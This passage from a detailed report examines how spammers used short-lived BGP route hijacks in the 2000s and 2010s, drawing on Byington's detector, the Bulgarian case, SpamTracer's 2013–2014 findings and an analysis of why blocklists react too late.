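Byington wanted software that would ignore this noise and still notice a spammer's route. His program kept its own copy of the routing table and, about once an hour, updated a score for each combination of prefix P and origin AS O:

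origin_count(P, O) = Σ 0.99^i × announce(P, O, i), summed over i = 0, 1, 2, …

announce(P, O, i) is 1 if O was announcing P i hours ago, and 0 otherwise. In effect, the program multiplies the old score by 0.99 each hour and adds 1 if the route is up. A new route that stays up scores 1 at the first count, 1.99 at the second and 1 + 0.99 + 0.9801 = 2.9701 at the third. Byington set the threshold for suspicion at 2.9, so a stable new route passes after three hours. If it stays up indefinitely, its score approaches 1/(1 − 0.99), or 100. Each sighting loses half its weight in about 69 hours.

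The program scored each pair of neighbouring ASes in the same way, by whether any route had recently contained that pair. A route was suspicious if its origin score or the score of any pair in its path was below 2.9. However, the program treated a new announcement as unsuspicious, whatever its path, if it replaced an unsuspicious route with the same origin and without a withdrawal in between. Byington ignored everything for the first 100 hours while the scores built up. He also varied the time between counts randomly around 59 minutes so that the counts would not synchronize with router faults that recur every hour.

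When a machine connected to the mail server, the program found the longest matching prefix for its address and logged the connection if that prefix was suspicious. If the route later disappeared, the program listed every sender that had used it in the three hours before the withdrawal. The method therefore avoided the mistake that Byington suspected in the 2006 study. It also worked for very large prefixes. An earlier warning system, Pretty Good BGP, ignored hijacks that covered other networks' smaller routes, although Byington thought a spammer would probably prefer such hijacks.

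### What the program caught

The program produced a case that needed investigation about once every three or four days. Byington's published log runs from 20 May to 20 July 2008, and he found an ordinary explanation for nearly every entry.

One case was a change of provider. The route for 195.234.182.0/24 disappeared on the morning of 21 May and returned three minutes later through a provider that the program had never recorded next to that origin AS. About six minutes after the route returned, a machine in the block tried to deliver mail. The prefix then remained announced, and about four hours later its path went back to the old provider.

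Networks often changed how they aggregated their routes. On 25 June, Telefónica del Perú's AS announced 201.240.0.0/18 for about four hours, and two machines inside it connected to Byington's server. Afterwards the same AS announced a /16 that covered both addresses. The Latin American registry had assigned that entire /16 to the company. Byington concluded that the company had been rearranging its routes and had temporarily announced smaller parts of its own block.

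A single routing change could make hundreds of prefixes look new at once. On 1 July the number of suspicious prefixes rose from 30 to 317 within an hour and had fallen to 20 three hours later. During that period a mail-forwarding service run by Tucows, a domain-name company, connected twice, once with spam and once with legitimate mail.

Almost all the other senders were already on the XBL, a blocklist of infected machines. That fits bots whose providers happened to be changing their routes, not a spammer using fresh addresses to get past blocklists, although a hijacker could by chance pick a listed address.

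The last entry looks most like a hit-and-run announcement. On 20 July, one machine at 77.126.172.115 tried to deliver mail over a route for 77.126.128.0/17 that lasted only ten minutes. But AS 9116, the origin of the /17, had long been announcing the enclosing 77.126.0.0/16 as well. The address stayed reachable through the /16 after the withdrawal, so the brief route would not have hidden the sender. Unless someone had forged the origin, AS 9116 was announcing part of its own network, and the mail probably came from an infected customer, since the sender was on the XBL.

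The case conflicts with the wording of Byington's conclusion that, in a 40-day test, he had never seen a mail connection from a prefix announced for less than two hours. The log covers about two months, so the ten-minute route may fall outside the test, or he may have discounted it because of the /16. Either way, the case shows that a longest-prefix match to a ten-minute route does not by itself prove a hijack.

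### No hijacks in 350,000 connections

The 40-day test covered about 350,000 mail connections, and Byington's servers rejected the mail from 97% of them as spam. He found no evidence that spammers used hijacked short-lived routes. If 1% of his connections had come over such routes and his program had recognised them, he would have found about 3,500.

Finding none does not rule out a few. If one connection in 117,000 had been of this kind, each independent of the others, he would have had a 5% chance of seeing none. But spam arrives in runs, and a single hijack could produce hundreds of connections or none, so counting runs makes more sense. By the same reasoning, the test is compatible with up to about three detectable runs reaching his servers every 40 days, or one every two weeks.

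This is good evidence that the technique was not a routine source of spam at those servers in mid-2008. It is weaker evidence against the 2006 estimate, which includes spam sent over flapping routes that Byington's program would have ignored as familiar. That estimate was also based on mail nearly three years older, and spammers may have changed their methods in between.

Byington acknowledged that he might have filtered out too much, and his scoring rule could have had that effect. Petach's notes describe one pattern in which announcement, spam and withdrawal repeated minute by minute. If such a route were up at every other hourly count, its score would pass 2.9 at the third sighting, after about five hours. The rule would then stop treating further spam as suspicious unless the path was new. It would also miss spam sent some time after the announcement. In the Florida university's typical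 case, the first spam came five hours after the announcement, which would have been long enough for a stable route to pass Byington's test.

He also had evidence only from his own mail servers, and other operators had different experiences. Five weeks after the date on Byington's paper, Suresh Ramasubramanian told NANOG that spammers mostly got their /16s by acquiring old blocks or the assets of defunct companies. Gilmore (2008), in *Revealed*, replied that he had seen "tons of spam runs" in which someone announced an unused block, or a smaller piece of a used one, and sent spam "for a few minutes / hours / days" before stopping. He added that this took no special technique, only an upstream provider willing to accept the announcement and pass it on.

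Gilmore's account is first-hand and describes the whole sequence. But he named no prefixes, dates or networks, so nobody could look up his cases in the routing archives. He also didn't explain how he had ruled out flapping routes or rented space, and he put "hijacked" in quotation marks. His runs lasted from minutes to days, so an unknown number would have been too long for Byington's program to catch. Both men may have been right, if such runs were familiar to an operator who could observe much of the internet but rare at any one set of mail servers.

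### The Bulgarian case

Byington's checks can show that a route was new, that it carried the mail and that no familiar network was behind it, but not whether the address holder had agreed to it. That question came up in a Bulgarian case that Vervier, Jacquemart and colleagues at first took for a hijack (*Malicious BGP Hijacks*, 2014).

Their system looked for prefixes that two ASes were announcing at once. It discarded conflicts between directly connected ASes, which made up about 75% of the total in 2012 data, because a network already on the path gains nothing by hijacking the prefix. It also discarded conflicts that lasted more than 48 hours, on the assumption that a victim would have noticed by then. The researchers compared the rest with mail to spam traps run by the security company Symantec. They also ran traceroutes to the spamming networks and examined traffic records from Munich's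 scientific network, which had more than 80,000 machines.

In February 2013, 2,331 prefixes raised alerts. Some belonged to the Bulgarian case, in which the researchers called the three networks Alice, Mallory and Bob.

| Period | Routes | Spam from the block |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 to 3 December 2012 | Alice, a hosting provider, announces a /16 | None noted |
| 4 December 2012 to 3 February 2013 | Mallory announces nine /24s inside Alice's /16 | Up to 80 messages a day at the traps |
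| 3 February to 20 March 2013 | Bob announces five of the nine /24s | Stops |
| From 20 March 2013 | Only Alice's /16 remains | None noted |

Alice announced the /16 throughout. For most of the two months in which Mallory was active, the conflict detector raised no alarms, because a /24 and the /16 containing it are different prefixes. It raised alarms on 3 February, when Bob began to announce five of Mallory's nine /24s and both networks were announcing them for a few hours. Mallory then withdrew all nine.

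Mallory looked like a hijacker. Its AS had never appeared in BGP before 4 December. The registry's records described it as a provider of virtual servers in Bulgaria, but the researchers found no trace of the company on the web. Unlike Bob, it reached the internet through its own upstream provider rather than through Alice.

The addresses were clearly in criminal use. The Munich records held 13,001 incoming flows from the nine prefixes, and 71% of these flows were attempts to deliver mail. Of the 925 addresses active there, 850 sent mail. The spam that reached Symantec's traps advertised 118 web domains, and 89 of those, registered at about the time the routes first appeared, resolved to addresses in six of the same prefixes. Symantec could not link any of the spam to a known botnet, so the spammers had probably set up the machines themselves. When Mallory's routes disappeared, the spam stopped,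 and several machines that had answered traceroutes for days became unreachable.

This evidence ties the spam to Mallory's routes far more firmly than the 2006 plots tie spam to the /8s, but it would look the same if Mallory had been Alice's paying customer. The researchers then searched more than a year of archived records from the European registry, where address holders can state which AS should announce a prefix. They found entries naming Mallory as the origin for the nine /24s, the first created on 4 December, the day Mallory's announcements began. Alice's account maintained these entries and the later ones for Bob, and the descriptions in Mallory's entries contained the initials of Bob's company.

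Vervier and colleagues also contacted Mallory's upstream provider, which said that Mallory had asked it to announce rented prefixes and that it had cancelled the contract after receiving complaints.

The study did not determine whether the address space was hijacked or rented. A hijacker might have broken into Alice's registry account and created the entries as cover, and in 2011 a password was the only protection on 86% of such accounts. Leitwert's *Malicious BGP hijacks can be deceiving*, a summary of the study, nevertheless states that the spammers had legitimately rented the space. Rental seems more likely. If an intruder had created the entries, Alice would have had to leave them unchallenged for two months while keeping the account up to date, and the reference to Bob's company would be hard to explain. The upstream provider's statement is weaker evidence because it repeats what Mallory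 had said, which a hijacker would also have said. Alice could have settled the question, but the paper reports no answer.

Vervier and colleagues concluded that spam coinciding with suspicious routes is not enough to prove a hijack, and that earlier cases needed re-examination. The Bulgarian case supports both points. They also wrote that the 2006 study's approach would have classified this case as a malicious hijack. That claim is less convincing, because Mallory's routes lasted two months, much longer than the study's one-day limit.

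The routes also lay inside space that Alice, an active company with up-to-date records, was already announcing. A spammer who announces an idle /8 for ten minutes is unlikely to be renting it, because no single holder could lease out a block that covers many organisations' addresses. But a spammer who briefly announces one organisation's idle /20 could be renting it, and an investigator would need a statement from the holder or a registry record from the time to rule that out.

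## Confirming hijacks: the campaigns of 2013 and 2014 and later evidence

The Bulgarian case looked like a hijack until the researchers found the registry records. Two of the researchers, Vervier and Thonnard, were also searching for hit-and-run announcements on a larger scale with a system called SpamTracer. They built it on the expectation that a spammer who hijacks a block and wants to stay hidden will soon give it up, so monitoring the route from the time the spam arrives should show it disappearing.

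In their first run, on data from April to September 2011, Vervier and Thonnard found 31,642 spamming networks with at least one routing anomaly. The system flagged 81 as possible hijacks, but 61 of those had ordinary explanations. None of the other 20 strictly matched the 2006 description, in which spammers take idle space for a day at most. Only one hijack was confirmed by the address holder, and it lasted five months. A spammer had given an American provider fake proof of owning the network of Link Telecom, a Russian company that had suspended its activity.

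In February 2014, Vervier presented 2013 data to NANOG showing 29 hijacked prefixes, 20 of which had been announced for four days or less. The full study, *Mind Your Blocks* by Vervier, Thonnard and Dacier (2015), covers January 2013 to June 2014 and contains the largest collection of cases from those years.

### A week of watching each block

Symantec's spam traps were receiving about 3.5 million messages a day from about 24,000 address blocks, but SpamTracer could monitor only about 8,000 blocks a day. It therefore drew a sample every hour, giving priority to blocks whose routes had appeared within the past 24 hours. It followed each block for seven days, running a daily traceroute to it and fetching the AS paths to it from six RouteViews collectors around the world. The AS paths show the route announced in BGP, and the traceroute shows where packets actually go.

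To measure how much a path had changed from one day to the next, the researchers used the Jaccard index:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The index for the paths on two consecutive days is the number of networks on both paths divided by the number on at least one. If Monday's path crosses networks P, Q, R and S, and Tuesday's crosses P, Q, T and U, the paths share two of six networks and the index is 1/3. Identical paths score 1. A low index counted as a sign of a possible hijack, as did a second origin AS, a block that became permanently unreachable, a lasting change in the number of hops, and a change in the countries along the way.

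The researchers scored each kind of anomaly between 0 and 1, then combined the scores into one number per block. Their formula gives different weights to different kinds of anomaly, and also to the highest, second-highest and lower scores, because a plain average would have hidden some of the best candidates. Vervier's doctoral thesis on the same experiment, *Detection, analysis and mitigation of malicious BGP hijack attacks* (2014), gives the example of a block that had a route for only the first four days of its week. The block scored 0.89 with the formula but would have averaged 0.07, because its many low scores outweighed a few high ones.

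They set these weights from experience, since they had no collection of proven hijacks to test them on. The lack of testing matters less because they used the score only to choose which blocks to investigate by hand.

### From 391,444 blocks to 2,655

| Stage | Address blocks |
|---|---|
| Sent spam to the traps and went through a week of monitoring | 391,444 |
| Scored above 0.75 | 437 |
| Turned out to be benign | 373 |
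| Judged hijacked | 64 |
| Shared a suspicious origin or upstream AS with the 64 | 2,591 |
| Judged hijacked in total | 2,655 |

For each of the 437 high scorers, the researchers looked up the block's earlier and later routes in the RouteViews and RIPE archives. They compared the announcement with registry records to find out who held the block and the AS numbers. They also searched operators' mailing lists for complaints and consulted the anti-spam organisation Spamhaus's list of criminally controlled address blocks.

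The thesis covers four more months than the paper, but has the same 437 candidates and shows how they divided.

| History of the block in the routing archives | Blocks | Vervier's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Same route for months before and after | 294 | False alarm |
| Old route disappeared | 37 | Benign |
| No route at the time of the supposed hijack | 32 | False alarm |
| Lasting change of origin AS | 6 | Benign |
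| New route that stayed up | 4 | Benign |
| Route only during the suspicious period | 60 | Hijack |
| Second origin AS for a limited time | 4 | Hijack |

Most of the 294 false alarms came from poor traceroutes. Many routers do not answer traceroute probes, and the gaps can make two days' paths look different. Short paths made this worse, because changing one network lowers the Jaccard index to 3/5 on a path of four but only to 11/13 on a path of twelve. One /18 with an unremarkable history scored 0.7545 largely because of routers that did not reply.

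The paper gives another main reason for the false alarms, which is that networks dropped out of the routing tables for hours or days and came back after the week of monitoring had ended. It also describes all 64 hijacked blocks as idle before the hijacks, whereas in the thesis the holders of four were already announcing them. The accounts agree that 85% of the highest-scoring cases were innocent, although all these blocks had drawn attention by sending spam or appearing on a list of bad networks. This is further evidence that spam combined with unusual routing does not reliably indicate a hijack.

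A route that exists only while spam arrives could still belong to someone leasing the address block. The better evidence that the 64 were hijacks is how the announcers identified themselves. In most cases, the origin AS had no recorded connection to the block's holder and sat behind a real upstream provider. In a smaller group, the path named the holder's own AS as the origin, but behind an upstream AS that had never served it before. Vervier and colleagues called such an upstream invalid only if it met several further conditions, including that its registered holder was inactive and that it carried no legitimate prefix at the time. Someone leasing a block has little reason to pose as the holder's network behind the AS number of a defunct organisation.

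The researchers traced the 64 blocks to only seven suspicious origin ASes and three suspicious upstream ASes. They then searched the archives for other blocks that these ten ASes had announced or passed on during the 18 months, and found 2,591 with the same kind of history. By their final count, 2,454 of the 2,655 announcements used a false origin, and the other 201 used the holder's AS behind a false upstream.

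The evidence that these extra blocks were hijacked is indirect, since they sent no spam to the traps. It depends on the assumption that the ten ASes did no legitimate business. If a real customer had briefly used one of those ASes to announce its own idle block, the search would have counted that block as hijacked.

### Why the total is not a rate

The data do not give a reliable rate of hijacking among spamming blocks. Of the 2,655 hijacked blocks, 2,591 sent no spam to the traps, so they do not belong to the 391,444 spamming blocks. The other 64 make up 0.016% of that total, but this figure is not a usable rate. The sample favoured new routes, which makes hijacks look more common than they were, while the researchers investigated only the top 0.11% of scores and may have missed hijacks below that. About 268,500 blocks scored between 0.25 and 0.75, where the scores could not separate hijacks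 from ordinary routing changes.

The archive search adds to the count without making it more representative. It could find only hijackers who used one of the ten known ASes, and it might miss a route that was announced and withdrawn between two stored snapshots of the routing table. Other hijacks never reach the public collectors. Network engineer Saku Ytti described one in a reply to Madory (2014) in the NANOG thread *Prefix hijacking, how to prevent and fix currently*. Microsoft was receiving a false route for part of a customer's address space, but the route was absent from about 200 other vantage points.

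Vervier and colleagues presented the total as proof that such hijacks were happening regularly, not as an estimate of how common they were. They still called the cases candidates and said they had no "bullet proof evidence" for them.

Over 18 months the traps received 4,964 messages from the 64 blocks, while about 3.5 million arrived from all sources on an ordinary day. If 1% of this spam had come over short-lived routes, the share Ramachandran and Feamster estimated for late 2005, that would have been about 35,000 messages a day. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the 1% included flapping routes and the 4,964 may leave out spam from unrecognised hijacks. But nothing in the 2013 and 2014 data suggests that hijackers sent nearly as much spam as botnets, and Vervier had told NANOG the same.

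### Short routes to small blocks

Of the 2,655 announcements, 85.5% lasted less than a day, ranging from 29 minutes to 23 hours and 47 minutes. Only 35 lasted more than a week, one of them for over eight months. The study defines "short-lived" as a week or less, so 2,620 blocks qualify.

Vervier's thesis gives a lower share, 75.6% of 2,713 hijacks. The 58 additional cases cannot explain the difference, because the percentages work out to about 2,270 hijacks of under a day in the paper and only about 2,050 in the thesis, which covers a longer period. The researchers must have revised some durations or measured them differently. By either count, at least three-quarters of the announcements meet the one-day limit used in the 2006 study.

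The blocks were much smaller than those of 2006. Among the short-lived hijacks, 92.6% were /24s, and the largest was a /17. A /24 soon runs out of fresh addresses, so the spammer has to move to another block. Byington's objection to the /8 cases, that the mail may have come over a narrower route, does not apply to such small blocks, because many providers ignore routes for anything smaller than a /24.

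Nearly all the blocks had been idle. For 2,261 of the 2,620, the archives held no earlier route. The rest had been off the routing table for six days to four years, with a median of about two years. All were properly registered and none was a bogon. Two-thirds of the registrations dated from before 1997, when record-keeping was often poor.

The hijackers seem to have taken blocks from active organizations as well as abandoned ones. The researchers looked up the holders of 100 blocks and found that 41 had apparently gone out of business and 59 apparently had not. An executive of the European address registry told them that operators commonly register public addresses and use them only inside their own networks. Some of the blocks that had never had a public route may therefore have been in daily use without anyone outside the company being able to tell.

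### The blocks that sent spam

Of the 64 blocks that sent spam to the traps, 58 were short-lived hijacks from February to May 2013, and six were long-lived ones. The 58 sent 4,149 messages, and the spam closely followed the announcements. This is the same kind of timing evidence as in 2006, but here other evidence accompanies it.

The messages advertised websites under 1,174 domain names, which resolved to addresses inside the same hijacked blocks and had usually been registered a few days before the hijack. An infected computer behind an unstable route does not explain this, because whoever prepared the websites had to know in advance which addresses would be available. None of the spam matched botnet signatures from the Composite Blocking List. However, the Bulgarian tenant's spam also had both of these features, so they show that the spammer controlled the block but not whether the holder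 had agreed.

To find out whether the same people were behind several hijacks, Vervier and colleagues grouped the messages with a clustering tool called TRIAGE. It compared each pair of messages by sending address, subject, date, advertised links and the registration details of the linked domains. It combined these similarities into one score and linked messages whose score was high enough, so no single feature had to match across a whole group.

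The tool produced 30 groups, which the researchers treated as separate spam campaigns. Ten campaigns each used a single prefix that no other campaign used, and 17 each used a single prefix that they shared with other campaigns. The remaining three each used several prefixes in turn.

One of those three campaigns sent 662 messages from 12 hijacked prefixes. It lasted 84 days according to the paper's description, or 81 according to its table, but spam arrived on only 24 days. When the campaign moved from one prefix to another, it switched to new domain names. Most of the domains had the same registrar and used the same privacy service to hide their owners, and the websites shared server addresses.

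The shared servers are the most convincing of these links, because two strangers are unlikely to host their scams on the same machine inside a stolen block. A large registrar and a privacy service, by contrast, have many unrelated customers. Cisco found a comparable link in the spam campaign it investigated, where 45 domains used with different IP addresses from one hijacked block were all registered with a single email address.

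The 12-prefix campaign is the closest match in the study to what Ramachandran and Feamster called spectrum agility, but this spammer moved between small blocks over weeks instead of using one enormous block for minutes.

### What the provider confirmed

The strongest support for the study came from a Belgian internet provider, EDPnet, which Vervier contacted through Belgium's national computer emergency team. One suspicious AS, AS57792, was an EDPnet customer. After many complaints about spam, EDPnet investigated and found that the customer was announcing address blocks it did not own. EDPnet confirmed 793 of the hijacks on the researchers' list, 770 short-lived and 23 long-lived, and ended the contract. The customer was working with a spammer apparently based in Russia.

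Routing data alone cannot establish who made an announcement, because the AS numbers in a path may be false, as the 2006 cases showed. A suspicious origin may therefore be another victim. EDPnet knew which customer was on the connection, so it could say that the announcements really came from that customer. It also had complaints from people who had received the spam, which did not depend on Symantec's traps.

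Even for these 793 blocks, the case is partly inference. EDPnet could say that its customer did not own them, but that does not rule out a lease. The thesis says that some of the victims also confirmed hijacks, but it credits the confirmation of these 793 to EDPnet. EDPnet was checking a list that the researchers had given it, so the two judgments are not fully independent. Still, leasing on this scale is hard to believe, because the customer would have needed agreements lasting a few hours each with hundreds of organisations around the world, many of them defunct.

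The hijackers also took a block that was in use, perhaps by mistake, which gives more direct evidence that they lacked the holder's consent. On 13 February 2014, AS57792 began to announce 196.1.114.0/24, which an Indian network was already using. Before then, about 90% of the networks that feed the RIPE collectors had the Indian route. During the next day and a half, that share fell to 58%, and 32% had the false route. A holder that had leased out the block is unlikely to have kept announcing it and lost part of its own traffic. Nine idle blocks appeared and disappeared behind AS57792 at exactly the same times, so whoever took the Indian block very probably took those as well.

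No provider has confirmed the other 1,862 cases in the paper, 70% of the total. They are probably hijacks, because they resemble the confirmed ones in duration, block size and history.

After losing its provider, AS57792 disappeared from the routing tables in March 2014, but it returned at the end of June with two new providers.

### What operators noticed in 2014

On 28 August 2014 Tarun Dua, who ran a network in India, told NANOG that an AS registered to a Russian company had started announcing 103.20.212.0/22, a block that his company held but had not yet put into use. He asked where to complain. Because his message came from the holder of the block, it is direct evidence that the holder had not consented to the announcement.

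Three days later Doug Madory of Renesys replied that he had been following the same operation for some weeks. Since late June, two AS numbers that had been out of use had been announcing address ranges from around the world, most of them idle. Each range was announced for an hour or two before the operation moved to the next. All the routes passed through a third AS, AS57756, which had also been out of use until then. Madory did not know whether the purpose was spam. He had written to the Russian network that carried the routes, and within days most of them had moved to another carrier, though he could not tell whether his email was the reason. By 4 September he had found the operation using a new set of AS numbers.

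*Using BGP data to find spammers*, which the routing-monitoring company BGPmon published on 3 September, identified the same networks by another method. SpamTracer starts from spam and then looks at routes, whereas BGPmon looked for ASes that repeatedly announced address space that was new to them. Its top ten included several related Russian networks, one of which was the AS in Dua's complaint. Most of that AS's new announcements began at about 9 a.m. Moscow time.

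BGPmon described a second campaign, which used the AS numbers of several companies in the Americas. One of these numbers had been absent from the routing table since January 2011. It reappeared in spring 2014 and was then used to announce about 1,000 new prefixes within a few weeks, typically eight at a time and for a few hours each. *BGP routing incidents in 2014, malicious or not?*, a review from early 2015, added that spammers had used dozens of idle prefixes in a single week. One belonged to an internet exchange point, where networks connect to one another.

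Vervier found five of the AS numbers from these reports in his own data, including AS57792. The overlap is good evidence that the routes existed and followed the pattern he described. It is weaker as independent confirmation because all three groups worked from BGP data, Madory and Vervier had compared notes, and Madory complained that BGPmon had not credited his post (BGPmon answered that it had used its own data and analysis). Dua's complaint and what BGPmon learned from providers about the traffic are the reports' most useful contributions, because they go beyond routing data.

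### The blocks with no visible spam

This traffic is relevant to the largest puzzle in the study, which is that the spam traps received nothing from 98% of the short-lived hijacks. Vervier and colleagues counted 2,562 such hijacks from June 2013 to June 2014. The prefixes were announced in groups of two to four that started and ended together. Some groups began seconds after the previous one ended, and at least two prefixes were being announced at any time throughout the 13 months.

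The researchers conjectured that somebody was using the blocks to host servers that had to keep moving, such as those that criminals use to control a botnet, but said they had no conclusive evidence. Vervier later searched traffic records from Munich's scientific network, logs of domain-name lookups and reports from Symantec's antivirus software. He found 557 scam-related domain names that pointed to the hijacked blocks, but they were on only 15 of the 2,601 blocks that the thesis assigns to this series. This gives some support to the hosting conjecture, but it is also what one would expect if spammers had put their websites next to their mail machines, as those of early 2013 had done.

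Spam is the better explanation for a good part of the series. EDPnet confirmed 770 short-lived hijacks, but only 58 short-lived hijacks in the whole study had sent spam to Symantec's traps, so at least 712 of the confirmed cases belong to the series with no recorded spam. EDPnet started investigating because of complaints about spam. The complaints may not have covered every block, but they show that the customer's spam was reaching people even though the traps recorded none from these blocks.

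According to BGPmon, one upstream provider said that all the outbound traffic was SMTP, mainly to Hotmail, Charter and Verizon. BGPmon did not say which of the two campaigns this provider had carried, but AS numbers from both appear in Vervier's data. A spammer with a list of real Hotmail customers could send a great deal of mail without hitting a spam trap. Vervier cited earlier research showing that spam traps mostly catch large campaigns and miss others. A server that changes address every few hours would also be awkward to run, although its operator could keep a domain name pointing to the current address.

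Vervier and colleagues thought that the precise timing pointed to automation, perhaps including the choice of blocks. But BGPmon found that one of the busiest ASes stopped between 24 and 26 December 2013 and again on 1 January, and concluded that the work needed some human action. The two conclusions are compatible, because other ASes could have kept the rotation going over the holidays, and a person could have prepared batches of prefixes for a program to announce on schedule.

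### Measurements after the campaigns

The hijacks continued after the period covered by the study's data. In July and August 2014 Vervier ran a detector based on the patterns he had found, and it listed an average of 17.3 suspicious blocks a day. That average includes a peak in early July that he attributed to a temporary change of settings. In an earlier test, the detector had flagged 1,562 cases that were not on his list of hijacks. By the end of 2014 he had checked 45 of them and judged them all to be hijacks. But all 45 involved the same two upstream ASes, so they are weak evidence about the other 1,517.

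Between September 2014 and March 2015, Jacquemart, Vervier and colleagues studied bogons, which are address blocks that have a public route although no registry has assigned them to anyone. The hijackers of 2013 and 2014 had left such blocks alone. *Demystifying the IP Blackspace* (2015) reported a large amount of spam and scam activity there, including a confirmed case in which criminals had announced unassigned space and sent spam from it.

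Much of this space was probably harmless, though. About 55% of the prefixes that left the researchers' list did so because a registry entry or an assignment appeared for them, so some of the announcers may have started using the space before the records were updated. Excluding two large routing leaks, only about 28% of the prefixes were on the list for a day or less, and half were on it for at least 12 days in a row. The researchers collected the routing tables only once a day, so a route lasting two hours had about a one-in-twelve chance of being recorded. Their figures therefore understate how common hit-and-run announcements were.

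In *Profiling BGP Serial Hijackers*, Testart and colleagues (2019) examined ASes that had repeatedly hijacked address blocks, often over months or years, and trained a classifier to find others with similar routing behaviour. It identified about 900, among them networks with signs of malicious activity and others that had merely misconfigured their routers. The study supports the view that a few persistent networks can account for many hijacks, as the ten ASes of 2013 and 2014 did, but it did not set out to measure how much spam arrives over short-lived routes.

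## Why blocklists and abuse complaints come too late

EDPnet acted on complaints about its customer, but only after the customer had announced hundreds of address blocks belonging to other organisations. Blocklists were no faster, since both blocklists and complaints depend on someone noticing the spam first. A spammer using short-lived announcements may have withdrawn the route before anyone responds.

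### How quickly a listing has to take effect

Before a blocklist entry can stop any spam, the list's maintainers have to observe spam from the address, decide to list it and publish the entry. The receiving network then has to refresh its copy of the list. If the spam starts as soon as the route appears, the entry takes effect after a delay of

L = observe + decide + publish + refresh

Suppose a route lasts for a time D, and a blocklist entry for its addresses takes effect a time L after the route is announced. If L is longer than D, the entry stops none of the spam sent during the announcement. If L is shorter and the spammer sends at a steady rate, the entry stops a share of (D − L)/D. The entry may also be useful after the route is withdrawn, but only if the same addresses return while they are still listed.

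All the delays in this example are assumptions.

| Step | Automatic list of single addresses | Hand-checked list of prefixes |
|---|---|---|
| Observe (first message reaches a spam trap) | 5 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Decide | 10 minutes | 8 hours |
| Publish | 5 minutes | 1 hour |
| Refresh | 10 minutes | 12 hours |
| Total delay L | 30 minutes | 21 hours 5 minutes |

Mail servers usually query an address list each time a machine connects, so its refresh delay is how long a server caches an earlier answer. The prefix list's refresh delay is 12 hours, the average wait for a network that downloads the list once a day.

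A 15-minute route is withdrawn before either entry takes effect. The trap receives its first message after five minutes, leaving ten for the remaining steps, which take 25 even for the automatic list. With a 20-hour route, the automatic list's entry could stop 97.5% of the spam from an address that stayed in use throughout. The hand-checked entry would take effect 65 minutes after the withdrawal. If the network downloaded the prefix list every hour, the average wait would fall to 30 minutes and the hand-checked entry would stop about 52% of the spam.

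The 97.5% figure depends on the address staying in use. A sender with a /24 could send for 20 hours while using each of the 256 addresses for less than five minutes. The automatic list would then add each address only after it had stopped sending. Listing the whole prefix would solve this but requires more evidence, because a mistake affects everyone who uses the prefix.

### Half the short-route spam came from unlisted addresses

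Ramachandran and Feamster could measure this directly, because their spam trap queried eight blocklists as each message arrived. An earlier study they cite found 80% of spam-sending addresses on blocklists, but it checked the lists two months after recording the traffic. Some of those addresses could have been listed far too late to stop the spam.

About 80% of all the trap's spam came from addresses that were on at least one of the eight lists when it arrived. For spam sent over short-lived routes, the share was only about half, and only about 30% of those senders were on more than one list. A mail server that used a single list would have caught less. SpamCop, the most aggressive of the eight, listed only about half of all spam sources, and some of the more aggressive lists were known for also blocking legitimate senders.

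Computers infected with the Bobax worm were more likely than the average sender to be on a blocklist, although most of them mailed the spam trap only once. Ramachandran and Feamster attributed this to spam that the same machines had probably sent to other domains earlier. A shared blocklist can therefore work even against a sender that never mails the same domain twice.

Blocklists probably listed a smaller share of deliberate hijackers than the published figure for short-lived routes suggests. Half of the senders on those routes were listed, which is surprisingly high if they were all using fresh addresses. Some of the listed senders were probably infected computers behind unstable routes. At the Florida university, ordinary instability could account for about a third of the spam that arrived over short-lived routes. If the same was true at the spam trap, and if those ordinary senders were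 listed at the usual rate of 80%, then about 35% of the remaining senders were listed. If ordinary senders made up half of the total, that share falls to 20%.

### Listings during the hijacks of 2013 and 2014

Vervier and colleagues had better evidence of who was hijacking than the earlier study did, and they found fewer listings. Of the 58 short-lived blocks that sent spam to Symantec's traps, Spamhaus had listed seven (12%) before the hijack ended. The two studies measured different things, since the earlier one looked up individual senders on eight blocklists and this one counted whole blocks on Spamhaus's lists.

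Blocklists have more time to catch longer hijacks, but most of the 35 that lasted over a week were still not listed. Six of them sent 815 messages to the spam traps, from addresses scattered throughout each block. None of the sending addresses was on a blocklist when its spam arrived. The listings that followed took between two days and two months.

| Long-lived hijacked blocks | Time until listing | Had they sent spam to the traps? |
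|---|---|---|
| 2 | Within 2 days | Yes |
| 2 | 2 weeks, after the hijack had ended | No |
| 1 | 1 month | No |
| 1 | 2 months | No |
| 4 | Never listed | Yes |
| 25 | Never listed | No |

Vervier and colleagues thought the blocks were listed quickly in the two fastest cases. Even then, the entries may have come too late for much of the spam, because most spam from these long hijacks arrived near the start. The 25 blocks in the last row are weak evidence against the lists, since those blocks may not have sent any spam.

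Nine of the 64 blocks that sent spam, or 14%, appear to have been on at least one of four blocklists. The slides by Vervier and colleagues give a total of 13 blocklisted blocks, but these seem to be seven short-lived and six long-lived blocks, and four of the long-lived ones had sent no spam to the traps.

Automatic lists can be much faster. In July 2008 Byington recorded a new route for a Russian provider's /20, and the Composite Blocking List detected a spam source inside it about seven hours after the block appeared. With that delay, a list could still block spam during the last 13 hours of a 20-hour route, but it would not help against a 15-minute route.

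The Russian case is only a partial counterexample, though. The /20 stayed up and looked like a provider's ordinary expansion, so the machine was probably a customer's infected computer. It had also tried to deliver mail to Byington while his program still classified the route as suspicious, which for a stable new route means the first three hours, so the attempt probably came before the detection. The seven hours are counted from the start of the route, and nobody knows when the machine began to send.

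More recent figures on listing speed come from phishing blocklists, which contain domain names instead of addresses. *Registration, Detection, and Deregistration* (2025) reports a median detection time of 42.4 days for domains on the Anti-Phishing Working Group's list. Other lists added the same domains even later, with median further delays ranging from 2.3 days to more than two years. These delays may include weeks in which a phisher owned a domain without using it, so they are weak evidence of how fast a list could react to a hijacked block. Still, the wide differences between lists on the same targets are a reason not to treat an address's absence from one list as evidence that it is clean.

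### Blocks that hijackers rarely use twice

Vervier and colleagues concluded that blocklisting an address block after its hijack was not particularly useful, because almost none of the blocks they identified had been hijacked more than once. A late entry could still help if a spammer hijacked the same block again.

Blocklists had listed only 13 of the 2,655 blocks, so they can't have been the main reason the hijackers moved on. A simpler explanation is that the hijackers had plenty of unused space. In July 2014, about 20% of all IPv4 addresses were allocated or assigned but unannounced. *Stop, DROP, and ROA* (Oliver, Akiwate and colleagues, 2022) still counted the equivalent of 36.7 /8s of allocated space without a route, or about 2.4 million /24s. At the 2013–2014 average of 4.82 hijacks a day, with one /24 taken each time, that space would last more than 1,300 years.

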